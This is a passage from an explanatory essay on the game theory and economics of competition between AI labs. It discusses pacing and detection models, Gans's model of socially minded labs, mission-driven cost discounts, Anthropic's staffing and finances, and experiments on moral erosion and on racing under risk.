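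In the example of the leader that slows down in vain, slowing down lowers the leader's expected payoff by only 1.5 percent. A lab with a modest concern for people outside the company might well accept that loss, and if its rival would follow, that concern could be enough to make both labs slow down.

A leading lab that slows down lets its rival catch up and perhaps overtake it. If the lab has a saviour premium, meaning it places extra value on winning because it believes it ought to be the one to win, it has an additional reason not to pause. That reason could outweigh its concern about society's losses.

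### Hidden progress

A firm can respond to a rival's speed only if it can observe that speed. AI labs often use their best models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A firm that speeds up can build a lead during that time, and it keeps the lead after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

In the middle region, pacing lasts only if cheating is detected quickly enough. With the numbers used above, detection can take at most about three years and four months if the danger is 7.5 percent a year, 13 months if it is 6 percent, and about six months if it is 5.5 percent. Detection has to be fastest where pacing is only slightly better than racing, because even a small lead then makes cheating worthwhile. Above the upper boundary, the danger alone deters cheating, however long detection takes.

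The time available to respond to a violation may also shrink as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between countries, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed development later would need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. The paper puts the critical window for a response at just under seven months.

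Labs could shorten the delay by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. A lab that does this may also benefit, because its rival then has less reason to race as a precaution.

Publishing how a model works would go further than revealing how capable it is. In Gan's model, if all labs publish every capability finding immediately, they slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and what they do publish also reaches rivals abroad.

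*Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, looks at firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would choose to stop even if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to detect a stop, both may race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would fall behind while the danger continued. If detection is fairly quick but not immediate, they do stop, but late, because each would prefer the other to stop first.

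Firms in this model also worry that a rival might be a type that never stops. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it makes stopping first safer but also means that a firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops.

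### Why danger restrains these firms

Tan's players race however large the catastrophe would be, because they expect the same loss whichever of them deploys first. The other two models let firms respond to each other over time, but the example of speed and safety shows that a larger catastrophe can slow firms even without this. Its firms choose only once, and the loser gets nothing. When each firm's loss from a disaster rises from 2 to 4, both cut their spending on speed from 14.8 to 9.4 percent. They slow down because a firm's haste makes its own system more dangerous, whereas a player in Tan's race cannot change how dangerous its system is. The danger from a rival's system still gives a firm in the example no reason to slow down.

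Waiting also achieves more in Fudenberg and Koh's race than in Tan's, where the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a leader that advances only as fast as safety improves avoids all danger until its rival catches up, and safety is better by then. When danger is high, this benefit is enough to make the leader slow down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of danger, the leader slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same.

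A player also loses less by coming second in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Tan's, where the second player gets nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's follower keeps earning profits and can catch up later, since their race has no finish line.

The AI industry has looked more like this second picture, since labs release one model after another and those behind the leader still have customers. But a lab that expects the first superintelligence to decide the race will behave more like Tan's players as superintelligence gets closer. Tan predicts that verification of AI research would slow the race during development but make the final "breakout" stage less stable. If so, labs that want a pause would do better to agree on it early, while second place is still valuable.

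### When a mission works as a commitment

In these models, a lab's safety mission can slow a rival only under fairly demanding conditions. The rival has to see that the lab is actually holding back. If a lab published its principles but hid its most capable AI systems, its rivals couldn't tell whether it was holding back, and they would have good reason to keep racing.

Abandoning the mission also has to hurt the lab. In the example of speed and safety, once the rival has cut its share to 13.1 percent, the committed firm could raise its value from 0.126 to 0.145 by secretly speeding up again. Unless it would lose more than that 15 percent gain by breaking its commitment, the rival should expect it to cheat. The rival can impose some of that loss by racing again, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that works only if the rival finds out in time, so a lab with a lot of secret progress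 needs to face some other penalty, such as losing staff who joined for the mission.

Rivals respond more when the lab's speed matters more to them. In a race with four firms, when one firm commits to a 10 percent share, the others cut theirs from 19.7 to 18.4 percent. With ten firms, they cut it only from 22.9 to 22.4 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab well behind the leaders has even less influence, and its restraint might make the leader less inclined to stop.

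Rivals must also believe that the lab would stop if they did. A lab that promises to be careful but says it can never let a particular competitor win may look to that competitor like a firm that would never stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, enough of this suspicion keeps both firms racing, even if the lab would have been glad to stop.

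## Can a socially minded lab displace unsafe products?

A careful lab that can't get its rivals to slow down might still hope to replace their products with safer ones. The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan who modeled three racing labs) took up this question in late 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired Altman and the company took him back. In *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans (2023) concluded that this plan would fail even under ideal conditions. The journal version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025), reaches the same conclusion for a somewhat different reason.

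### The players and their products

Gans assumes that AGI is possible and its risks are real, but that a safe version can be made cheaply and some funders will give up profit to get it. These assumptions strongly favor a socially minded lab. The funders set up such a lab to minimize the use of unrestricted AGI, meaning products without safeguards. In the 2023 version of the model, the lab has to break even, so its safe product must earn back its development cost. It competes with a for-profit firm that can also develop AGI, at considerable cost, and will sell whatever earns the most.

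The two labs first race to develop AGI, and the loser can then decide whether to pay to develop its own. After that, they choose which products to release and what to charge. Some users would pay extra for an unrestricted product, while others don't care. A for-profit firm with no competitor would therefore sell both kinds, as Gans explains in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, a blog post about the model. Selling the safe product at a low price to users who don't care lets the firm charge the others more for the unrestricted one.

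An example with invented numbers can reproduce the argument. A firm has 100 potential users, each willing to pay up to $20 for a safe product. They would pay more for an unrestricted product, and the extra amount is spread evenly across users from $0 to $40. Serving a user costs the firm nothing. Without competitors, the firm earns the most by charging $20 for the safe product and $40 for the unrestricted one. Half the users buy each, so the firm earns $3,000.

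### Competing for users

Suppose the entity now offers a safe product too. If the firm kept selling its own safe product, the two would undercut each other until safe AGI was free, and the firm would have to cut the price of its unrestricted product to $20. The firm earns more by withdrawing its safe product and selling only the unrestricted one. Its best price is then $20 plus half the entity's price.

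| Entity's price | Firm's price for unrestricted AGI | Users of unrestricted AGI | Entity's revenue | Firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity stays out | $40 | 50 | none | $3,000 |
| $20 | $30 | 75 | $500 | $2,250 |
| $8 | $24 | 60 | $320 | $1,440 |
| Free | $20 | 50 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Pays users $20 | $10 | 25 | −$1,500 | $250 |
| Pays users $40 | $0 | 0 | −$4,000 | $0 |

When the entity enters at $20, the number of people using unrestricted AGI rises from 50 to 75. The unrestricted product used to cost $20 more than the safe one and now costs only $10 more, so more users think it is worth the difference. If the entity charges less, some of them switch back to safe AGI. But even if the entity gives its product away, 50 people use unrestricted AGI, as many as if the entity had never entered. At any price above $20, nobody would buy the entity's product, so the firm would carry on as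 before.

In his blog post, Gans similarly argues that the entity changes nothing if it enters with high prices, and increases the use of unrestricted AGI if it tries to compete. If the firm will enter the market anyway, the entity does better to stay out. Its win-lose gap is then negative, meaning that by the entity's own standard, winning the race and having the firm follow is worse than losing to the firm.

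### Getting there first

The entity's best hope is to develop AGI first and leave the firm too little revenue to make following worthwhile. Let F be the cost of developing AGI, R_comp the firm's revenue if it has to compete with the entity, and R_safe the entity's revenue if it has the market to itself. The entity can keep the firm out and still break even only if

R_comp < F ≤ R_safe.

In the example, R_safe is $2,000, because all 100 users would pay $20. If the entity would respond to competition by charging $8, R_comp is $1,440. If development costs $1,800, the firm would stay out and nobody would use unrestricted AGI. If it costs $1,200, the firm would enter, and the entity could not recover its costs, because a safe product earns at most $500 in competition.

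Even at a cost of $1,800, the entity would first have to win the race. The firm has more to gain from winning, because

R_both > R_safe,

where R_both is the firm's revenue from selling both products without a competitor. If extra spending brings AGI sooner, the entity can spend up to $2,000 before it fails to break even, while the firm can spend up to $3,000. This advantage doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The firm could always sell just the safe product, and it adds the unrestricted one only because that brings in more money.

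Gans therefore predicts that a for-profit firm will win and that the entity won't change which products people use. The entity could still speed up development. In the example, a firm without a rival could develop AGI for $1,800, but it would have to spend slightly more than $2,000 to be sure of beating the entity. The extra spending would make AGI arrive sooner, and just as many people would use the unrestricted version.

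In his blog post, Gans anticipated the objection that OpenAI was already winning and replied that nobody had developed AGI yet. OpenAI has since recapitalized as a for-profit company, so a win for OpenAI would no longer clearly contradict his prediction.

### From impossible to unaffordable

In 2023, Gans wrote that a socially minded entity competing with for-profit firms has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimize the use of unrestricted AGI. In the 2025 version of the paper, the entity can do so, but only at "a prohibitive financial cost".

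The change in wording suggests that the later model includes losses that the break-even rule had excluded. The table shows both versions. The entity can't reduce unrestricted use below 50 as long as it charges for its product or gives it away. Paying people to use safe AGI can drive the unrestricted product out of the market, but this costs $4,000, more than the firm could earn as a monopolist.

The revision also links the two stages. In the published abstract, the entity fails to reach AGI first because of the cost of competing, whereas the 2023 abstract treats this as a separate failure. The link is probably that a firm has little to fear from a rival that can't afford to compete, so it goes ahead and develops AGI.

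Because the obstacle is financial rather than logical, a funder might be able to overcome it. In the example, reducing the number of unrestricted users from 50 to 25 costs $60 for each user won over, and winning over the other 25 costs $100 each. A funder who believed that each user of unrestricted AGI did $200 worth of harm would consider this worth the money. The funder might not even have to pay, because a firm that expected the socially minded lab to pay users $20 each would foresee revenue of only $250 and would not spend $1,800 on development. But to be deterred, the firm would have to believe that the funder would keep paying after the firm entered the market.

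### If customers prefer safe products

Gans assumes that removing the safeguards never makes a product less valuable to users. A defender of safety-motivated labs could reply that many customers, especially businesses, prefer safeguards. Suppose half the users would pay less for an unrestricted product than for a safe one, with the difference in value spread evenly from −$40 to $40. This halves every number of unrestricted users in the table. An entity that charges $20 in competition then earns $1,250 instead of $500, and the firm earns $1,125 instead of $2,250.

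If development costs $1,800, the entity can now keep the firm out without cutting its price. But it would still probably lose the race to be first, because the firm could earn $2,500 by selling both products, while the entity could earn only $2,000 from safe ones. Preferring safety helps the entity less than one might expect, since the firm can sell safe products too.

The assumption that the firm already knows how to make a safe product may matter more. If it didn't, it would sell only the unrestricted one, to 75 users at $30 each. An entity that competed at $8 would then reduce unrestricted use to 60 users, and one that published its safety methods would reduce it to 50, because the firm would start selling a safe version too. Gans allows for this in his blog post, where he thinks socially minded developers might at best make safe products a little easier to produce, so that for-profit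 firms have an incentive to sell them.

By publishing, the lab would make the firm's products safer but would also speed up the race. The firm's revenue as a monopolist would rise from $2,250 to $3,000, which would give it more reason to race.

### If the danger doesn't come from use

Gans's entity measures harm by how many people use unrestricted AGI. This assumption suits harms such as fraud, which grow with use, but it suits an AI takeover much less well, since a single system could take over, perhaps before anyone had bought it. Most defenders of safety-motivated labs would therefore reject the assumption.

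If the danger comes from the firm having built an unsafe system at all, rather than from how many people use it, the argument against competing largely disappears, because the rise from 50 to 75 users no longer matters much. A fall from 50 to 25 wouldn't matter much either, so taking customers from the firm would help only if it prevented or delayed the firm's development of AGI. The entity would then have a saviour premium and want badly to be first. But it would have only $2,000 to spend against the firm's $3,000, so Gans's argument about the race still holds.

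The danger might also depend on how carefully developers work. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious lab can lower the risk by getting its rivals to take more care. In Gans's model, the entity can't reduce harm this way, because the harm depends on which product people use, not on how hastily it was developed.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, find that the price a socially minded firm should charge for AI depends on the harm it cares about. Concern for users' welfare favors a lower price than a profit-maximizing firm would charge, while concern about workers losing their jobs can favor a higher one.

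Gans doesn't share the founders' wish to keep risky products off the market. The economist Daron Acemoglu proposed confining AI to safe domains, and Gans objected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that this would hold back discovery and leave experimentation to a few. He accepts that there are risks but is optimistic about managing them after release. His optimism is more plausible for harm from everyday use than for an irreversible catastrophe.

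### If the lab has other people's money

The break-even rule is still relevant even though AI labs have spent far more than they earn for years. Investors cover these losses because they expect future profits, and they would put more money behind a firm that could earn $3,000 than behind an entity limited to $2,000. The entity could raise as much as the firm by promising to sell unrestricted AGI too, but then it would be doing what it was set up to prevent.

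Donations are different because they don't have to be repaid. In the example, a gift of $1,000 would let the entity match the firm's spending in the race. If the entity won, the firm would stay out as long as development cost more than the firm could earn in competition. This assumption, and therefore the result, need not hold for a lab with rich enough donors. The result mostly holds for a lab that depends on investors.

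### If the lab can change the rules

The entity in the model can affect its rival only by developing and selling products. It can't persuade a government to ban unrestricted AGI or persuade other labs to adopt its safety standards, and defenders of safety-motivated labs would probably object most to this limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed, according to The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The agreement is some evidence that a lab's leader can influence the debate, though a rival gives up very little by agreeing in public.

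Even a modest influence on the law could outweigh the effect on users. If the entity competes at $8, unrestricted use rises from 50 to 60. But if its presence at the frontier also raises the chance of an effective ban on unrestricted AGI from zero to more than one in six, expected use falls below 50. If the entity charges $20, that chance must exceed one in three.

Gans's result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what a lab can achieve through the market. He ended his blog post by suggesting that lasting safety would take a global effort run by governments.

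## Does a mission make racing cheaper?

A mission can speed up a lab without changing how much it wants to win. If people work for less, invest on easier terms or buy more because they like the mission, each step forward costs the lab less relative to what it can earn. In a race, the lab will usually spend at least part of the savings on going faster.

### A 20 percent discount

Suppose that in Doraszelski's race between two firms, one firm's mission makes any given effort 20 percent cheaper and changes nothing else.

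| Who gets the discount | Mission firm's effort | Rival's effort | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.167 | 0.167 | 3.0 years |
| The mission firm | 0.199 | 0.172 | 2.7 years |
| Both firms | 0.206 | 0.206 | 2.4 years |

The mission firm raises its effort by 19 percent and spends 14 percent more on research each year, even though research has become cheaper. Its rival also speeds up slightly, because its place in the race is now worth less. When both firms get the discount, competition between them removes most of the benefit, and the value of the race to each firm rises only from 0.064 to 0.066.

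A sincere wish for restraint may be too weak to offset the discount's effect. To return to its old pace, the firm with the discount would have to value its rival's victory about 26 percent as much as its own. A lab with the same discount that valued its rival's victory less than that would race harder than a firm with no mission.

In this model, a firm's effort depends on the prize divided by the cost of research, so a prize 25 percent larger would have the same effect on the mission firm as the discount. Customers who prefer a careful lab increase its prize, and so can speed it up just as lower-paid staff can.

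### Staff who share the mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, explain why committed staff are cheaper. They had schools, hospitals and charities in mind. Their employer can't observe effort, so it pays everyone the same minimum wage and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. The employee chooses the probability of success, e, at a personal cost of e²/2. An employee who also values success for its own sake, by an amount θ, chooses

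e = b + θ.

If success is worth π to the employer and θ to the employee, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ exceeds π. If another employer makes a good enough offer, the employer has to raise the bonus to match it. In the following example, success is worth 0.6 to the employer and 0.2 to a committed employee.

| Employee | Outside offers | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
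|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | Poor | 0.30 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Shares the mission | Poor | 0.20 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Wants only money | Good | 0.50 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Shares the mission | Good | 0.30 | 50% | 0.15 |

When outside offers are poor, a committed employee succeeds more often than an uncommitted one, and for a smaller bonus. When outside offers are good, both work equally hard, and the employer's only advantage is the committed employee's smaller bonus. A bidding war therefore raises everyone's pay, but employers can still pay committed employees less. Besley and Ghatak cite some supporting evidence from American hospitals. For-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofits do, and nonprofits tied top executives' pay more closely to financial results as competition grew.

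Stern (2004, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*) tested for such a discount among biologists finishing their postdocs. Many had several job offers, so he could compare what different employers would pay the same person. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered lower pay, usually quoted as about a quarter less. The discount is hard to see when comparing different people, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

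Some of that quarter may be an investment, since publications help a scientist get the next job. Wanting to publish also differs from wanting to prevent a catastrophe. A safety-motivated lab that kept its findings secret might lose some of the discount that Stern found.

### Do AI labs get the discount?

Hiring data suggest Anthropic has an advantage, but they can't establish that its mission is the reason. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. It said some of this was to be expected because Anthropic was the hot new startup. Fortune (2025) gave safety as one reason for joining, with the former OpenAI researcher Jan Leike as its example.

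Anthropic's lead in keeping people was much smaller. According to SignalFire, 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. These people were hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so those at Anthropic joined a far smaller company. By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees, and their median time there was about nine months, according to an investor's estimate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

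More recent figures compare hires with departures, a ratio that mostly measures growth. Anthropic made 22 research and engineering hires for each departure in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, while DeepMind was down to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026, according to data from the firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 staff and lose 100. The one that doubles in size makes 11 hires per departure and the one that grows by a tenth makes 2, although people are equally likely to leave either.

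Safety is clearly not the only thing that attracts or keeps researchers. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), a recruiter ranked Anthropic first among American technology companies whose staff are hardest to poach, but ranked xAI and the data company Palantir ahead of DeepMind.

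Evidence about pay would be more useful, but most of it comes from Anthropic. In 2025, when Meta was offering individual researchers enormous pay, Amodei said that Anthropic wouldn't match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, and that employees were staying anyway (reported by OODA Loop). If so, some people turned down money, though they may also have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more. A year later, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) that Amodei was warning staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission.

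Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the company's prospectus that its staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month. If we generously assume that the same people would have cost a third more without the mission, which is the same as the 25 percent discount for Stern's biologists, the mission saved about $570 million that quarter. Mowshowitz puts revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin at 11 percent, which implies costs of roughly $15 billion. The mission would then have lowered total costs by less than 4 percent. In the race above, a 4 percent discount would raise the firm's effort by 3 percent and bring the discovery forward by about three weeks.

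The wage bill probably understates what committed staff are worth, though. Without the mission, a lab might be unable to hire some of its best researchers at any salary, and a few of them can make a large difference to how fast its models improve. Automation takes away some of this value by making labor a smaller part of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. But they also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, which makes each employee's diligence and judgment matter more.

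### Donors and friendly investors

Besley and Ghatak expect donors, like committed employees, to choose organizations by their mission. OpenAI's beginnings fit this well. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, and roughly $130 million eventually arrived as donations, including $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the risks of AI. Donations are the cheapest kind of funding because they require no repayment or return, but these fell far short of what OpenAI wanted to spend.

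Anthropic sold shares from the start. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led its first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. He was then a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Their motives probably helped Anthropic raise money before it had a product. It is less clear that the two men accepted a lower return, because the shares rose sharply in value. Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange sold its stake in 2024 for more than twice the purchase price.

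By Mowshowitz's figures, those two rounds make up half a percent of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026. Anthropic might not exist without that early money, but the money can do little to make its research cheaper today.

A discount on capital would be more valuable now than a discount on pay, because Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing. If investors require a 15 percent return, $10 billion of computers that last four years cost a lab about $3.5 billion a year. If investors accepted 10 percent for the sake of the mission, the annual cost would fall by a tenth, to about $3.2 billion. But a lab that needs hundreds of billions has to raise most of it from ordinary investors, and few of them are likely to accept a lower return.

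Investors who accept a low return can also make a lab more patient. If one firm in Doraszelski's race discounted the future at 2.5 percent a year instead of 5, its effort would fall slightly, from 0.167 to 0.162, because it would mind waiting less. So cheap capital speeds up a lab mainly by paying for more equipment. When equipment isn't the constraint, the added patience may slow the lab down.

### Customers who want a careful supplier

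Anthropic is well placed to profit from a reputation for safety because it sells mostly to businesses, which tend to worry more than individuals about what a supplier's product might do. Enterprise customers provided about 80 percent of its revenue as of June 2026, and more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026).

Those figures measure how much customers buy, not why they chose Anthropic. Buyer surveys mentioned in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* found persistent problems with reliability and security in generative AI, so a lab that did better on both could attract customers. But a bank that wants its data kept private is not paying for work on preventing human extinction. A profit-maximizing lab could offer the same thing, as in Gans's model, and critics suspect that safety is partly branding.

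Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 suggests that reputation matters less to customers than the product. Revenue grew by 45 percent over the three months, which Mowshowitz considers poor by Anthropic's standards. He mainly blames models that compared badly with rivals', but also mentions problems over data retention. Nothing obvious had happened to Anthropic's mission that quarter, and customers appear to have responded to quality. This is one commentator's reading of a single quarter, so it can't rule out a smaller effect of reputation.

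### What a mission costs

A mission can also reduce the prize. In the example with the 20 percent discount, a firm that lost 20 percent of the prize by sticking to its principles would return to an effort of 0.167. If it lost more, the mission would slow it down.

Anthropic has given up some business. In 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk after it refused the Trump administration's request to remove guardrails from its AI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Such a label can cost a company business with other defense contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic also gave up sales for a time by keeping its Mythos model from general release and giving it to partners, who used it to find and close security holes. It still overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup. Rooney (2024) reported in *Anthropic Is Lining up a New Slate of Investors* that the company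 had also ruled out money from Saudi Arabia.

Staff who work for a mission are also harder to redirect. Besley and Ghatak warn that employees become less productive when an outsider, such as a donor, changes the mission, and that an organization closely matched with its staff is resistant to change. In their model, if employees have poor outside offers and a new policy halves the committed employee's attachment from 0.2 to 0.1, the employer has to raise the bonus from 0.20 to 0.25, and the chance of success still falls from 40 to 35 percent. An employee who came to think the project harmful would need a larger bonus than one who had never cared about it.

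*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with former employees and others, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that the company has at times struggled to preserve that culture as it grew. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on AI autonomously building more powerful AI. A few public departures don't show that the company's research has slowed, and counting them misses the people who stay and argue against a release.

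Departures can also speed up the race by creating a competitor. Seven committed employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, though Nolan's sources also mention personal conflicts. In Doraszelski's example, adding a third profit-maximizing firm cuts the average wait to 1.8 years, while giving one firm a 20 percent discount cuts it only to 2.7.

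## What do experiments and other industries show?

The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe the same AI race both with and without a careful lab. It comes from experiments that tested parts of the theory on students and online volunteers, and from a few real contests in other industries between an organization with a mission and one without.

### An AI race for £2

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a little more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead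 at the end won a prize worth £2.

Only players who won or tied risked losing earnings because of Unsafe choices. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing all earnings from the race, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Players chose Unsafe about 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and about 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't. They had also expected players' choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but found no link. The 10 percent group, which they added later, took more risks than the others, so players didn't ignore the danger completely. Still, a winner in the 90 percent group who chose Unsafe as often as the average player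 had about an even chance of losing everything. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report that Unsafe choices at that level of risk fall to about 2 percent in a simple model where successful strategies spread.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe next. People would behave this way if their choices were strategic complements. But players in the same pair share a history, which can make them look as if they are reacting to each other. In an analysis that gave every pair its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

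The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a fifth in one analysis and a quarter in another, and only the second estimate was statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that leaders were more likely to choose it again. The game's rules can explain the effect where it does appear. Only winners bore the consequences of their risks, so a player who was losing had little reason to be careful.

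An AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the losers and people outside the race. Players in the experiment could also see each other's choices after every round, which labs usually can't. They were all playing for their own money, so the experiment tests how rivals respond to caution but doesn't directly test the effect of missions.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17 percent of the time (GPT-5-nano) and 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), compared with 56 percent for people. This is a weaker test, because a model can return a valid move without understanding the game. In a quiz, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time.

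The models' reactions also depended on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading (33 percent against 20). When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading than when it was last (63 percent against 50). Results like these are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

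### "Someone else would do it anyway"

A lab that regards a system as dangerous may build it anyway because it expects a rival to do so. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied this excuse by offering people €10 to let a mouse be killed. Of those who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all the mice died if even one person took the money. In these groups, 59 percent took it, and every group lost its mice. (They were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

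People who thought that somebody else would probably take the money were much more likely to take it themselves. From these beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only about 9 percent would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. If only 9 percent had done so in the groups, nearly half of the groups would have saved their mice. At 46 percent, fewer than one group in a hundred would have. The excuse that somebody else will do it anyway therefore does the most harm where nearly everyone has scruples, because it makes a group that might have held back almost certain to go ahead.

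In a second experiment, people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. One selfish choice was enough to cancel the whole group's donations. When members of a group decided one after another, hardly anyone chose the charity after learning that somebody had already taken the money. By then, it was true that their choice made no difference to the charity. That excuse is less true for AI labs, because a lab that holds back after a rival has released a dangerous system can still reduce the number of such systems or delay the next one.

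People seem much more willing to do harm for profit when others could easily take their place. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, set up markets in which each trade canceled a donation for measles vaccines. Each person could make only one trade in one market and up to three in another, so a refusal could reduce the total. In these markets, 16 and 32 percent of people attempted trades that gained them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. In a third market, where any one person could serve all the demand, 83 percent attempted such trades. A group made up only of people with middling scruples behaved no better, so a few ruthless traders did not cause the result. Participants considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets.

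Selling AI to users resembles the first two markets, because computing power is limited and rivals may not be able to serve every customer that a careful lab turns away. Research is more like the third market, because a single lab is enough to make a discovery. If people who run labs think like these participants, the excuse will tempt them most in research, where the race is fiercest.

*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) gives more hopeful results, which are consistent with a clear social norm limiting people's use of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. But the participants in Ziegler and colleagues' study also had a norm, and they broke it. An agreed standard for AI safety might therefore restrain labs only if they also faced consequences for breaking it.

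### Does competition wear down ethics?

In a 2013 experiment, Falk and Szech reported that 46 percent of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, but 76 percent would in a market. But people in the market decided repeatedly, while those on their own decided only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) attributed the difference to this repetition rather than to trading with others.

Much ethical behavior can survive competition when sellers have a harmless alternative. In Bartling and Weber (2013), *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, six sellers and five buyers traded a product worth 50 to the buyer. Sellers could make a version at no cost that took 60 from a bystander with each sale, or spend 10 to make a harmless one. About 45 percent of the products sold over 24 rounds were harmless, whereas people who cared only about money would have traded only the harmful version.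 Buyers paid more for the harmless version, but less than 10 more, so buyers and sellers shared the cost of protecting the bystander.

Adding sellers lowered prices but slightly raised the share of harmless products. Bartling and Weber suggest that buyers who paid less were more willing to spend some of the savings on the bystander. Ziegler and colleagues report that people who made the same choice outside a market picked the harmless option 14 percentage points more often. The published article, by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), added a sample from China, in which the market reduced fairness slightly more.

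This is encouraging for a lab that hopes customers will pay for safety, a possibility Gans's model rules out. But the harm in the experiment was certain, fell on one bystander, and cost little to avoid. A seller of the harmless product also didn't risk losing the whole market by being slower. And a 45 percent market share would be a poor result if one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe.

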